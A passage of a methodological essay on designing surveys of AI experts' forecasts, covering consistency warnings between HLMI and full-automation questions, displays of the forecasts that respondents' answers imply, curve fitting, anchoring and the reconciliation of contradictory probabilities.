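In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) used a tree for a single-author forecast. He multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps, to reach about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. This method guarantees that the result agrees with its components, but small changes in them can change it a lot. Raising all six answers from 80% to 90% raises the product from 26% to 53%, and few people can tell reliably whether they believe a step is 80% or 90% likely.

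FRI has also used conditional trees in AI forecasting, but to identify informative questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change their views on AI risk. Eight superforecasters then made conditional forecasts, which the researchers used to estimate how informative each question would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The study did not test whether a tree makes people's beliefs more coherent.

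### The contradictions that remain hidden

The main objection to constrained formats is that they prevent inconsistent answers without showing whether the respondent's beliefs were coherent. Suppose a question tree starts with the chance of HLMI by 2046, which the invented respondent puts at 50%. The respondent then gives a 5% chance of FAOL by that year if HLMI has not arrived. Because HLMI entails FAOL, the software calculates a 52.5% chance of FAOL.

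If the tree instead starts with FAOL, the respondent might give FAOL a 20% chance, and HLMI an 80% chance if FAOL has arrived. The software would then calculate a 16% chance of HLMI. The same person would have forecast both 50% and 16% for HLMI, depending only on where the tree begins. Either set of answers would pass every consistency check, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that the respondent's beliefs conflict.

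The balls and bins raise the same concern. Since Delavande and Rohwedder assigned the formats at random, the people using balls were probably about as prone to confusion as those typing percentages. The balls may have hidden that confusion, but they may also have removed its cause. Date bins, for example, would have matched how some people in AI Impacts' 2023 survey seem to have read the three deadlines, as separate periods.

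A designer can reduce this problem by giving a random subset of respondents the unconstrained format. The contradictions in that group would indicate how many the constrained format is hiding or preventing. A designer can also leave a supposedly impossible answer available. For HLMI and FAOL, respondents could divide 100% among four outcomes for 2046: both milestones reached, only FAOL, only HLMI, or neither. Under the entailment rule, "only HLMI" should get 0%. Someone who gives it 30% has either made a mistake or rejects the idea that machines able to do every task could do every occupation. Including "only HLMI" lets people who reject the entailment report what they believe.

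### How a live warning works

A warning avoids the hidden-contradiction problem if the software saves what the respondent entered before seeing it. For HLMI and FAOL, the procedure could be:

```
h = chance of HLMI by year s
f = chance of FAOL by year t, where t is no earlier than s
save h and f as the original answers

if h - f > tolerance:
    show the warning and record that it appeared
    let the respondent change h, f, both or neither
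    if hard check: repeat until h - f <= tolerance
    if soft check: continue after one warning

save h and f as the final answers
```

With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the invented respondent's answers of 50% and 20% trigger the warning. If the software kept only the final answers, the researcher couldn't tell who was consistent from the start and who changed their answers after the warning.

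Peytchev and Crawford (2005), in *A typology of real-time validations in web-based surveys*, classify checks by what the software computes, how the survey implements them and how they involve the respondent. They developed the typology because they thought survey designers were using or avoiding such checks based on untested assumptions. Separating the computation from the other two is useful here because comparing h and f is easy, and most of the difficulty lies in what happens after the comparison.

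A hard check blocks respondents until they change their answer, while a soft check warns them but lets them keep it. Hard checks suit unambiguous errors, such as a probability of 130%. They are a poor fit for the HLMI and FAOL pair, because an expert who rejects the entailment would have to misreport their beliefs or leave the survey. They also don't guarantee coherence. With a 10-point tolerance, the invented respondent could raise FAOL from 20% to 40% and continue, even though their answers would still break the rule.

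Some answers that look like obvious errors should also get a soft check. Someone who enters 2033 as a number of years probably means the calendar year, but an expert could believe that full automation is two thousand years away, so the software should ask for confirmation rather than reject the answer.

The software can show a warning as soon as answers conflict or wait until the respondent submits the page. An immediate warning reaches people while they still remember their reasoning, but it can interrupt them before they have finished. Someone dividing 100% among five outcomes will have the wrong total until they fill in the last box, so an early error message would be pointless. A running total would show them the current sum without marking it as an error.

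List Apart's *Inline Validation in Web Forms* provides some evidence for immediate feedback in ordinary web forms. It describes a usability test of a registration form with 22 people and recommends real-time messages to reduce errors and effort. A registration form is a weak guide to forecasting because users usually know their own e-mail address and only have to type it correctly.

If the HLMI and FAOL questions are several pages apart, the warning has to show both answers and both definitions again. The definitions may help more than the reminder of the rule. Conrad, Couper and Tourangeau (2003), in *Interactive Features in Web Surveys*, cite research in which people answered more accurately when interviewers could explain what a term meant. They also note that people may not click on a definition, because they can answer without it and may not realize they have misunderstood the term.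 A warning could therefore display the definitions without requiring a click.

### Neutral and leading wording

A fairly neutral warning for the invented respondent would be:

> You gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2045 and full automation of labor a 20% chance by 2046. If machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, full automation should be at least as likely. You can change either answer, both or neither.

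A leading version would be:

> Your forecast for full automation of labor is too low. HLMI includes every occupation, so please correct this answer to at least 50%.

The leading version assumes that the respondent accepts the entailment and that the HLMI forecast is the right one, and it also supplies a number. If many respondents then answered exactly 50%, the researcher would learn little about their views on automation.

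Even the neutral version can create a demand effect, since people may infer from any warning that they should change something. It also gives the HLMI answer first, which may make that answer seem like the standard for the other. The designer could randomize which milestone comes first. They could also ask some inconsistent respondents to review the same two answers without mentioning a conflict. If these respondents revised as often as those who saw the warning, explaining the rule would have had little effect on revisions.

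### What live prompts do to answers

The best experimental evidence on prompts shown during a survey concerns people who answer too fast, not people who contradict themselves. In *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017) ran experiments with members of US survey panels. The software timed seven questions that required numerical answers, such as how many overnight trips the respondent had taken in two years. Anyone who spent less than 350 milliseconds per word saw a message saying that they seemed to have answered very quickly and inviting them to go back. A control group saw no message.

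The table covers people who answered too fast at least once. It omits the percentages who quit for the last experiment because that experiment's data included only completed questionnaires.

| Experiment | Fast answers: no prompt | Fast answers: one prompt | Fast answers: prompt every time | Quit: no prompt | Quit: one prompt | Quit: prompt every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
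| 2 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 2.7 | – | 2.1 | 0.3% | – | 0.3% |
| 5, first wave | 2.5 | – | 1.9 | – | – | – |
| 5, second wave | 2.6 | – | 2.1 | – | – | – |

The prompts reduced fast answers every time, although the overall difference in Experiment 3 was not statistically significant. A single prompt worked about as well as repeated ones. Prompts worked equally well early and late in the questionnaire, and still worked when the same people returned for a second wave.

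If one message makes people more careful from then on, a warning about HLMI and FAOL may also change how they answer the extinction questions. That helps if the researcher only wants better data, but the later answers no longer show how often experts contradict themselves without help. To measure that, researchers can put the first live warning after the relevant questions or give some respondents no warnings.

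Slower answers were not necessarily more accurate. Experiment 4 used arithmetic problems, so Conrad and colleagues could check the answers. Among prompted respondents, 22.6% got at least six of seven right, compared with 22.0% of the others. Fast respondents who changed their answers were no more accurate than those who didn't. Prompting did help people with some college education but no bachelor's degree, raising the share who got at least six right from 16.0% to 22.2%. The researchers attribute this to the problems being neither too easy nor too hard for that group.

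Revising two forecasts to make them consistent can make them less accurate, because the respondent may change the one that was closer to the truth. For a forecast about 2046, nobody can check for decades whether this happened.

In a milder approach tested in the same experiment, half of the respondents were asked before the first question to commit to reading carefully and thinking about their answers, and 99% agreed. The commitment reduced the average number of fast answers from 2.4 to 2.0. Among college graduates, it raised the share who got at least six problems right from 26.8% to 38.8%. Most AI researchers have degrees, so a commitment might suit them, and it doesn't suggest any particular answer. But respondents only promised to be careful, and it is unknown whether such a promise would make someone notice that HLMI covers every occupation.

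### Effects on abandonment

Conrad and colleagues conclude that prompts had very little effect on abandonment. Only the comparison between repeated prompts and no prompts in Experiment 1 was statistically significant. However, each comparison involved so few people that it could easily have missed an increase. Across the first four experiments, 8 people quit in the groups without prompts and 36 quit in the prompted groups, which were only about 1.6 times as large. In these combined data, prompts appear to have raised abandonment from about 0.3% to about 0.8%, which is still a small increase for a general survey.

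Other kinds of feedback can do much more damage. Conrad, Couper and Tourangeau (2003) describe an experiment in which 3,179 people started a lifestyle survey, and half of them saw a progress indicator showing the percentage they had completed. The researchers varied how quickly that percentage rose. With no indicator, 12.7% of respondents quit. When the indicator rose slowly at first, 21.8% quit, and when it rose quickly at first, 11.3% did. The questionnaire was equally long for everyone, so the slow start seems to have discouraged people from continuing.

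A warning on the second page could similarly discourage experts by suggesting that the rest of the survey will be just as demanding. This is another reason to place warnings late, especially as prompts worked equally well there in the timing experiments. A warning about a contradiction may also annoy experts more than one about speed, because it casts doubt on their reasoning and resolving the contradiction takes more effort than slowing down.

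### What AI surveys have used

The software for AI Impacts' 2023 survey can't have blocked every falling probability or every calendar year entered in the wrong place, because the researchers found both in the answers. It could have shown soft warnings, which would have let the same errors through, but no known published account of the survey mentions any.

Totals of 100% appear in both the AI Impacts and the FRI results, but the totals alone don't show whether each survey rejected other sums as they were entered or corrected them later. The same is true of percentiles in the right order.

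No AI expert survey is known to have warned respondents during the survey that their forecasts contradicted each other. A survey the size of AI Impacts' could test whether such a warning changes people's answers. If about a third of 2,778 respondents gave FAOL a much later date than HLMI, as the 2023 answers suggest, more than 900 people would qualify for the warning, and researchers could randomly withhold it from half of them. That sample would be large enough to detect an increase in the share of people abandoning the survey as large as the one the slow progress indicator caused. It would be too small to detect an increase from 0.3% to 0.8%, which would take roughly 3,400 people in each group.

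## Showing respondents what their answers imply

A survey can show all respondents what their answers imply and ask whether it looks right, whereas a warning reaches only those whose answers conflict. For example, if someone gives three dates for HLMI, the software could calculate and display the chance of HLMI by 2076 that those dates imply. Showing this implied forecast can reveal that the respondent doesn't believe it, even when their answers break no rule. It may also annoy people less than a warning, because it doesn't suggest that they made a mistake.

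### The feedback loop

The most detailed versions of this design come from expert elicitation, which turns specialists' knowledge into probability distributions. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, is a package of documents, templates and software for this. A facilitator who knows how to elicit probabilities usually works with a group of experts, but according to the SHELF home page, the method needs only trivial changes to work with a single expert.

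MATCH is a free web tool that runs SHELF's software in a browser. Morris, Oakley and Crowe (2014), in *A web-based tool for eliciting probability distributions from experts*, describe a loop that works as follows:

1. The expert makes a few judgments, such as a median and two quartiles (the values with a 25% and a 75% chance of being too high).
2. The software fits a probability distribution to them.
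3. It displays quantities the expert did not state, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles.
4. The facilitator asks whether these look acceptable.
5. The expert either accepts the distribution or revises a judgment, and the software fits a new curve.

For the second step, MATCH uses least squares. If the expert gives probability pᵢ to the quantity being below xᵢ, and F is the candidate curve, the software picks the curve's parameters to minimize

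Σ (F(xᵢ) − pᵢ)².

AI Impacts fits its gamma curves by the same criterion, so its analysis already includes the first two steps of the loop, but not the later ones.

MATCH accepts judgments in five forms, including tokens in bins, and can give feedback in a different form from the input. If an expert has placed tokens, the facilitator can read out the two values that split the fitted curve into equally likely thirds and ask whether the three ranges seem equally likely. The expert then has to consider the same belief in a different form and can't as easily repeat the first answer.

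SHELF also has the facilitator challenge experts' judgments before fitting any curve. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) explains that experts start with the lowest and highest values they find plausible, then imagine someone reporting that the true value lies just outside that range. If they would believe the report, the range is too narrow.

### Fitting a curve to the invented respondent's answers

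The invented respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2032, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080, which is 6, 19 and 54 years from 2026. One curve that suits such answers is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution. It has two parameters, a median and a spread. The median is 19 years. The 10% answer implies a spread of 0.90 and the 90% answer a spread of 0.82, so a compromise of 0.86 comes close to both. The chance of HLMI within t years is then

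P(T ≤ t) = Φ((ln t − ln 19) / 0.86),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For 2076, t is 50, the expression in brackets is about 1.13, and the probability is 87%.

The software can now put HLMI and FAOL side by side for the years in the FAOL question:

| Year | Lowest HLMI probability the answers allow | HLMI probability on the fitted curve | The respondent's FAOL answer |
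|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 10% | 23% | 5% |
| 2046 | 50% | 52% | 20% |
| 2076 | 50% | 87% | 50% |

The FAOL answer for 2076 passed the strict check, but it looks much less plausible beside an implied 87% for HLMI. The display also makes the conflict at 2036 look bigger, with a gap of 18 points instead of 5. The curve adds almost nothing at 2046 because the respondent gave a date only one year earlier.

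Suppose the respondent thinks the 87% for 2076 is too high. They move their 90% date for HLMI from 2080 to 2120, and the software refits the curve. The 2076 figure falls only to 82%, and the 2036 figure rises from 23% to 27%, although the respondent has said nothing new about the next ten years. The curve has only two parameters, so changing the late answer also changes the early part of the curve. The respondent may then correct the 2036 figure and shift another one. A survey that repeats this process therefore needs either a more flexible curve or a limit on the number of rounds.

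### How much depends on the choice of curve

The respondent's answers give no specific reason to choose a lognormal curve. AI Impacts uses gamma curves, and the least-squares gamma fit to these answers has a shape of about 1.63 and a scale of about 15 years. The table compares what the lognormal curve, the gamma curve and the three answers alone imply.

| Displayed figure | Lognormal | Gamma | Range the answers allow |
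|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI by 2028 | 0.4% | 2% | 0–10% |
| Chance by 2036 | 23% | 24% | 10–50% |
| Chance by 2046 | 52% | 51% | 50–90% |
| Chance by 2076 | 87% | 90% | 50–90% |
| Chance of HLMI after 2100, or never | 6% | 2% | 0–10% |
| Year by which the chance reaches 95% | 2104 | 2088 | 2080 or later, or never |
| Year by which the chance reaches 99% | 2166 | 2115 | 2080 or later, or never |

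The choice between a gamma and a lognormal curve changes the figures for the years in the FAOL question by only one to three points, far less than the gaps between HLMI and FAOL. The effect is much larger in the tails, where the gamma curve makes HLMI by 2028 about five times as likely as the lognormal does and puts the 99% date half a century earlier. A respondent who objects to "99% by 2115" might have accepted "99% by 2166", so part of their reaction is to the analyst's curve, not their own answers.

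The middle figures sometimes depend more on the method used to calculate them. With the respondent's original answers, the lognormal and straight lines between the three answers gave results only two percentage points apart. After the respondent moves the 90% date to 2120, the lognormal gives HLMI an 82% chance by 2076, while straight lines give about 67%.

*Getting Started with SHELF* contains a similar case. In its example, experts judge what percentage of voters will choose a candidate in a leadership election. They give a 25% chance that the share is at most 25%, a 50% chance that it is at most 30% and a 75% chance that it is at most 40%. The software fits ten families of smooth curves to these answers. At each of the three points the experts gave, the curves agree to within three percentage points. But the 5th percentile, which the experts did not give, ranges from 2.08% of voters to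 20.0%. If the facilitator had shown them these figures, the experts might well have objected that 2.08% was too low, or perhaps that 20.0% was too high.

Choosing the best-fitting curve helps only a little, because a close fit to three judgments is weak evidence about what someone believes beyond them. MATCH reports which family of curves comes closest to the judgments. For the invented respondent this is the lognormal, which is within about one percentage point of every stated probability, while the gamma is off by about two on each.

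Both curves also rise toward 100%, which implies that HLMI is certain to arrive eventually. A respondent who thinks there is a 5% chance that it never will can't express this by changing the dates. The software would have to let respondents enter the probability of "never" first, then fit the curve only to the remaining probability.

For the AI Impacts data, Adamczewski shows that the least-squares criterion makes some of these problems worse. It gives a five-point error the same weight near 50% as near 99%, although the error near 99% is a far larger change in belief. So when a gamma curve can't match all three answers, least squares tends to fit two of them well and the third poorly. In his examples, the third is always the 10% or the 90% answer. He estimates that least squares fits more than 15% of the responses extremely poorly. Fitting with log loss instead avoids the worst cases, and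 his interpolated curves match all three answers exactly.

Neither change has much effect on the survey's combined forecast, because most of the individual fits were acceptable. The choice of fitting method would matter more if AI Impacts began to show respondents their own curves. An error that has little effect on an average of more than a thousand curves would be obvious to the respondent whose 90% had become 99.98%, and who would reasonably stop trusting the tool.

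### What to put on the screen

The simplest display restates a belief in another question format. The respondent's 50% date of 2045 becomes "a 50% chance of HLMI by 2045, and a 50% chance that it takes longer or never happens". This needs no fitted curve. It could also help explain why AI Impacts' fixed-year and fixed-probability questions produce different forecasts, since nobody knows whether individuals would keep their answers after seeing them in the other format. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which format is more accurate and give them equal weight. If most respondents changed their answers after seeing them restated, and mostly in one direction, researchers would learn which format people prefer on reflection, but not which is more accurate.

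To restate the answers for years the respondent did not mention, the software must either fit a curve or show the range the answers allow. The statement "Your answers put the chance of HLMI by 2076 somewhere between 50% and 90%" is true whatever curve the analyst prefers, but it is so vague that few people would disagree with it. Dividing the future into three equally likely periods is a good compromise. For the invented respondent, the lognormal and gamma curves both put the dividing lines at about 2039 and 2054, so the question "Is HLMI about as likely before 2039 as after 2054?" hardly depends on which of the two curves the analyst uses.

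A display can also show the tail, such as the year by which the chance reaches 95%. Respondents may have thought least about the tail, so feedback could teach them most there, but the tail also depends most on which curve is fitted. The designers of MATCH avoid asking experts for the 5th and 95th percentiles because people tend to be overconfident about them, though the tool can display them as feedback. Recognizing a wrong figure may be easier than producing a right one, but an experiment by O'Hagan suggests that people attach little meaning to the exact percentage. He asked participants on a training course to imagine driving a taxi to Heathrow Airport, a trip that normally takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a journey time they were 95% confident of beating, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. This was a single small sample,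 but if the result is typical, respondents who approve "95% by 2104" may be agreeing only that HLMI will very likely have arrived by then.

To make the tail of the forecast curve more concrete, the survey could use SHELF's imagined report and ask, "Suppose it is 2100 and HLMI has not arrived. How surprised would you be?" A respondent who would be only mildly surprised has reason to reject a curve that gives this outcome a 2% chance.

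The display most relevant to HLMI and FAOL shows respondents what their answers to one question imply about the other. The software can use the HLMI answers and the entailment rule to calculate the lowest coherent FAOL forecast, such as 50% by 2076. Adding the lognormal curve raises that minimum to 87%, but this figure assumes both the shape of the curve and that occupations are bundles of tasks, and the respondent never made either assumption. If the respondent rejects the figure, the researcher can't tell which assumption they object to. It would be clearer to leave out the curve and state the condition on the screen: "If machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, your HLMI answers imply at least a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2046."

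Respondents are then asked only whether the implied figure looks right. They aren't asked to choose between conflicting answers, and those who say the figure looks wrong may revise either forecast or neither.

### What is known about the effects

No known study has measured how often experts revise their forecasts after seeing what their answers imply, or whether the revised forecasts are more accurate. Practitioners recommend this feedback because it makes sense and their experience supports it. Morris and colleagues describe their tool and report that users tend to find the token method easiest, but they present no test of whether the feedback improves anything.

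O'Hagan compares SHELF, a complete elicitation protocol, with its main rivals and concludes that nobody can say which captures experts' knowledge most accurately. A proper test would randomly assign many real experts to different protocols and have them answer many questions in their field whose answers later become known. Most existing experiments test small parts of the process, such as stating one probability, and use non-experts, often psychology students.

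AI surveys could supply some of this evidence. HLMI is too far off for forecasts of it to be scored, but the 2023 AI Impacts survey also covered 39 narrow tasks, and the combined forecast gave most of them at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Researchers could show a random half of respondents what their answers about these tasks implied, then compare the two halves' accuracy as the tasks were achieved or the deadlines passed. They could count revisions immediately if the software saved the original answers.

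Unlike SHELF, such a survey would also have no facilitator. MATCH lets a facilitator and an expert in different places look at the same screen during a phone or video call, but this isn't practical for thousands of respondents. Written instructions are a doubtful substitute. O'Hagan describes a European Food Safety Authority elicitation in which experts received detailed instructions by email, but clearly had either not read them or not fully understood them, judging by their answers. AI researchers are more used to probability distributions than most experts, but they are also answering an unsolicited survey. They are more likely to understand a sentence such as "your answers imply a 50% chance by 2045" than a density plot with two shaded tails.

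### Anchoring on the displayed figure

The main risk is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. O'Hagan demonstrated this with about 180 participants on ten training courses. They learned that in the 2011 census, 18.8 million people in England and Wales reported either no religion or a religion other than Christianity. They then estimated the probability that more than 8 million of these people were Muslims, and that more than 2 million were. A random half got the 8 million question first, and nobody could see the second question before answering the first. Those who started with the 8 million question gave higher probabilities on average for both questions. This was true within every course, except for one question in one course.

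The participants weren't a random sample of any population, as O'Hagan acknowledges, and they weren't judging their own field. But the anchor in that experiment was only a number in a question. A figure that software presents as the consequence of a respondent's own answers has more authority, so it could easily have a stronger anchoring effect.

SHELF tries to limit anchoring by asking experts for their lowest and highest plausible values before their median. The only anchors are then numbers the experts supplied themselves, and these pull in opposite directions. Showing them a fitted percentile adds an anchor they didn't supply, with no opposing one to balance it. If the invented respondent sees 87% for HLMI by 2076 and then raises FAOL from 50% to 80%, they may have recognized the logical connection or simply moved toward the larger number.

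The survey should collect every forecast it needs before showing any implied figure, so that at least the first answers are not influenced by it. It can show the range that the answers allow, such as 50% to 90%, so that the respondent sees a low number and a high one together. It can also hide the curve until respondents have finished entering numbers. O'Hagan warns that experts placing tokens in bins may aim for a nice shape instead of thinking about the probabilities, and an editable curve seems likely to tempt respondents to do the same.

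Researchers could also measure the anchoring directly by randomizing which curve they fit to each respondent's answers. After giving three dates for HLMI, half of the respondents would see the probability of HLMI arriving after 2100 implied by a lognormal curve, and the other half would see the probability implied by a gamma curve. For the invented respondent, these figures would be 6% and 2%. Everyone would then state their own probability. Because the curves would be assigned at random, a consistent difference between the groups' final answers would show how far people adopt the analyst's figure.

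### The Elicit thread and other uses in AI forecasting

No AI expert survey is known to have shown respondents a fitted curve or an implied forecast. The closest case is a 2020 discussion on the online forum LessWrong. Participants drew their timelines for human-level AI with Elicit, a tool built by the organization Ought that turned probabilities for date ranges into a smooth distribution. They then posted the pictures with their reasons. *Reflections on AI timelines forecasting thread*, a review by one of the organizers, reports that 14 people shared forecasts and two of them, Ben Pace and Ethan Perez, revised theirs in the comments. Several others changed their minds elsewhere.

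Two revisions among 14 volunteers, with no comparison group, can't show how well the display works. Participants also saw each other's curves and objections, so they were not reacting only to what their own answers implied. The review suggests that pictures might help because the date ranges encouraged people to attach each probability to an assumption, and odd features such as sharp peaks were easy to spot. Pace, for instance, had put 30% on the world reaching a stable state in which nobody builds such a system before 2100. He redrew his forecast after another participant called this wildly optimistic and after noticing that he had accidentally put some of the probability just before 2100 instead of after it.

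Perez's case shows that a display can misrepresent a forecaster's belief, and that an accurate one can give him a reason to change it. He had meant part of his forecast to be spread evenly over the years to 2100, but Elicit's smoothing made it tail off. He remarked on the difference only after the organizer calculated the curve from his written description. When he saw the even spread drawn accurately, he thought it looked slightly odd and that ending it at 2100 was a bit arbitrary.

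The review also proposes calculating overall timelines from simpler judgments. Forecasters would give the probability that existing methods are enough, that AI needs a new paradigm, or that something stops its development, and a range of dates for each case. The software would combine these by the weighted-average rule and show the result. This resembles a question tree, except that the forecaster can see the result and object to it. The organizer did this for Perez, substituting another participant's forecast for part of his own. The median moved from 2046 to 2040, and Perez thought the combined curve better represented his views after reading the thread. He also found it rather optimistic and wondered whether its components counted some of the same scenarios twice, which he might never have considered without seeing the combined curve.

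Proposals based on the AI Impacts data have so far concerned how to analyze responses after the survey closes. Adamczewski recommends pooling HLMI with FAOL, using better curves, and displaying how widely experts disagree, but he does not suggest showing respondents their own curves. The tools for doing so largely exist, since his curve-fitting software has an interactive web page. AI Impacts plans to use his code for future rounds.

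## Asking respondents to resolve a contradiction

In a reconciliation, the survey shows respondents two of their answers that conflict and the rule those answers break, then asks them to decide which to change, if any. Respondents who are shown an implied forecast don't have to make this decision, since they can object to the forecast or let it pass. A soft warning also lets people keep both answers, but it doesn't ask them why. Reconciliation lists keeping both as an option and asks respondents who choose it to give a reason.

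### What the respondent sees

For the invented respondent, the screen would show the 50% chance of HLMI by 2045 and the 20% chance of FAOL by 2046, along with both definitions. It would state the rule in the same conditional form as the neutral warning, and then list the options:

> - Change my forecast for HLMI
> - Change my forecast for full automation of labor
> - Change both
> - Keep both
>
> Please say briefly why.

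A respondent's reason for changing or keeping an answer can be more useful than the revised number. A respondent who typed the wrong figure and one who had never connected the two questions might both raise FAOL to 50%. A third might keep 20% because they were thinking about when employers would adopt the machines. Only the third reason would give the researcher grounds to rewrite a definition. In an experiment on investment choices reported in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked the first 321 participants to explain their decisions in their own words and gave the next 275 a list of reasons. An AI survey could collect open-ended reasons in a pilot and use them to write the list for the main survey.

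Benjamin and colleagues also asked participants a preliminary question, which was to choose between the statements "It makes sense to have the same choice in both questions" and "It makes sense to have different choices." The equivalent for HLMI and FAOL would be to ask experts whether the rule applies at all. An expert who thinks it doesn't has explained the conflict and has no reason to change either forecast.

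Fixing one conflict can create another. If the respondent raises the probability of FAOL by 2046 to 60% but leaves it at 50% by 2076, the later date now has the lower probability. The screen should therefore show the other answers for the same milestone, and the software should repeat the check once. Benjamin and colleagues went through their participants' conflicts twice per session. Participants who attended both sessions faced an average of 9.9 inconsistent pairs on the first pass and 6.8 on the second, so one pass left much of the inconsistency unresolved.

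### Different repairs, different dates

The invented respondent could settle the conflict at 2046 in several acceptable ways. The table assumes that 2076, the year the respondent gave for a 50% chance of FAOL, is the first year in which they think the chance reaches 50%.

| Decision | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Raise FAOL to 50% by 2046 | 2045 | 2046 |
| Lower HLMI to 20% by 2046 | 2076 or later | 2076 |
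| Move both to 35% by 2046 | After 2046, depending on the later answers | After 2046, depending on the later answers |
| Keep both, because the definitions differ | 2045 | 2076 |

In the second row, the respondent has changed their mind only about 2046, but HLMI moves by at least 31 years because the FAOL answers now limit it at every date and don't reach 50% until 2076. Lowering HLMI also means giving up the original 10% chance by 2032, because the respondent put FAOL at only 5% by 2036.

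A newspaper that quotes only the HLMI date would print 2045 in two of these cases and 2076 or later in another. The date quoted from a whole survey would also depend on how respondents resolved the conflict. If most AI Impacts respondents raised their FAOL probabilities, the much-quoted HLMI date would stay the same and the FAOL date would move decades earlier. If most lowered their HLMI probabilities, the HLMI date would move later. Nobody can predict from the existing data which would happen.

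Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory of subjective probability, wrote in 1954 that "an inconsistency is typically removable in many different ways" and that the theory gives no reason to prefer one of them. He suggested that people revise the opinions they are unsure of to fit those they are sure of, but complained that he knew no way to make "sure" precise.

### Reconciliation by the analyst

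Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) quote Savage's complaint and try to answer it in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*. They treat a person who states probabilities as an imperfect measuring instrument. A surveyor's measurements of angles and distances rarely fit the laws of geometry exactly, so the surveyor adjusts them until they do. An analyst can adjust a person's stated probabilities in much the same way.

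Their model has three elements. A stands for the events, π for the coherent probabilities the person would give if they could express their beliefs without error, and q for the probabilities they actually state. An investigator has beliefs about all three:

p(A, π, q) = p(A) × p(π | A) × p(q | π).

The first factor is the investigator's own view of the events. The second describes how well the person's coherent beliefs match what happens, and the third describes how far the person's stated probabilities differ from those beliefs. The investigator has to be coherent, because otherwise someone would need to reconcile the investigator's probabilities too, and so on without end.

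The analyst can put this model to two uses. In what Lindley and colleagues call the internal approach, the investigator estimates what the person really believes:

p(π | q) ∝ p(q | π) × p(π).

In the external approach, the investigator works out what to believe about the world after hearing the answers:

p(A | q) ∝ p(q | A) × p(A).

The two approaches can give very different results. In one of their examples, a person gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 30% chance. The internal approach estimates the person's real belief in the event at 65%. The external approach gives the investigator a probability of 77%, because the example assumes a skilled forecaster whose leaning toward an event is good evidence that it will happen. AI experts have no track record on HLMI from which to judge such skill, so the internal approach is more usable here.

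If the errors are roughly normal and the investigator has no strong prior view of the person's beliefs, the internal approach reduces to least squares. The analyst chooses the coherent probabilities that minimize

Σ wᵢ (qᵢ − πᵢ)²,

where the weight wᵢ is larger for answers the person is surer of. One subject gave probabilities for five possible causes of his own death that added up to only 83%. With equal weights, the method raises each of them by 3.4 points.

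The method also works for conditional forecasts. In another example, a person gives a 70% chance of an energy crisis, but a 50% chance if a new solar technology arrives and an 80% chance if it doesn't. The technology has a 50% chance of arriving, so the weighted average of the two conditional forecasts is 65%. The reconciled figure is 67%, closer to this average than to the direct forecast of 70%, because errors in the two conditional answers partly cancel out.

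The paper's worked examples all involve equations, but least squares can also be applied to the HLMI and FAOL rule. With equal weights, the respondent's 50% and 20% both become 35%. Lindley and colleagues sometimes use log-odds instead, a scale on which a change from 1% to 2% is larger than a change from 50% to 51%. Both answers then become 33%.

To find the weights, they asked the subject for a range around each probability and took the width as proportional to its standard deviation. Suppose the invented respondent would accept anything from 30% to 70% for HLMI, but only 10% to 30% for FAOL. The HLMI range is twice as wide, so its variance is four times as large and the FAOL answer gets four times the weight:

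(1 × 50% + 4 × 20%) / 5 = 26%.

This turns Savage's vague "sure" into something a survey can ask about. It requires an extra question for each answer, and responses to that question may be rough.

The model's main weakness for AI surveys is that it treats every conflict between answers as a mistake in how respondents express their beliefs. If the respondent read FAOL as adoption by employers, 20% may be what they believe about adoption. Averaging it with their HLMI forecast then gives a number that describes neither event, and the analyst couldn't tell this from the two numbers alone.

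Lindley and colleagues also consider telling people to resolve their own inconsistencies as they think best. They accept that this would often be possible, but prefer an explicit model because it identifies the information needed to reconcile the answers and provides a rational way to use it. For HLMI and FAOL, it makes more sense to ask the respondent first, since only the respondent knows what they counted as an occupation. The least-squares figure could be a sensitivity check for people who skip the screen, as long as the researchers report it separately.

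### Experiments on people shown their own violations

Savage once faced a contradiction in his own answers, when the economist Maurice Allais gave him some choices between gambles. His answers violated one of his own axioms, that an outcome two options share should not affect the choice between them. Savage reversed one of his choices and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais considered the original choices reasonable.

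In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether arguments would change how 29 people chose between hypothetical gambles. Participants who had violated Savage's axiom read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. Everyone then chose again. Few changed their choices, and violating the axiom remained the most common pattern. Because everyone read an argument against their own choice, people eager to please the researchers would have switched in both directions. The sample was small, so the experiment is weak evidence about how many people can be persuaded.

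In a laboratory experiment reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates, which of six standard rules of choice they wanted to follow. One was transitivity, meaning that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C. Subjects could let a rule make a choice for them or choose for themselves, and this decision could affect their pay. About 85% accepted each rule. Subjects then chose between gambles picked to produce violations. When their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they saw the rule and the choices side by side and could give up the rule, change the choices, do both or do neither.

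The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as preferring C to A after choosing A over B and B over C. Only about 10% of subjects accepted these absurd rules, but those who did went through the same procedure. A shorter online experiment with 500 people focused on independence, a standard rule closely related to the axiom Savage violated, and on its opposite. The table shows what people did about each conflict.

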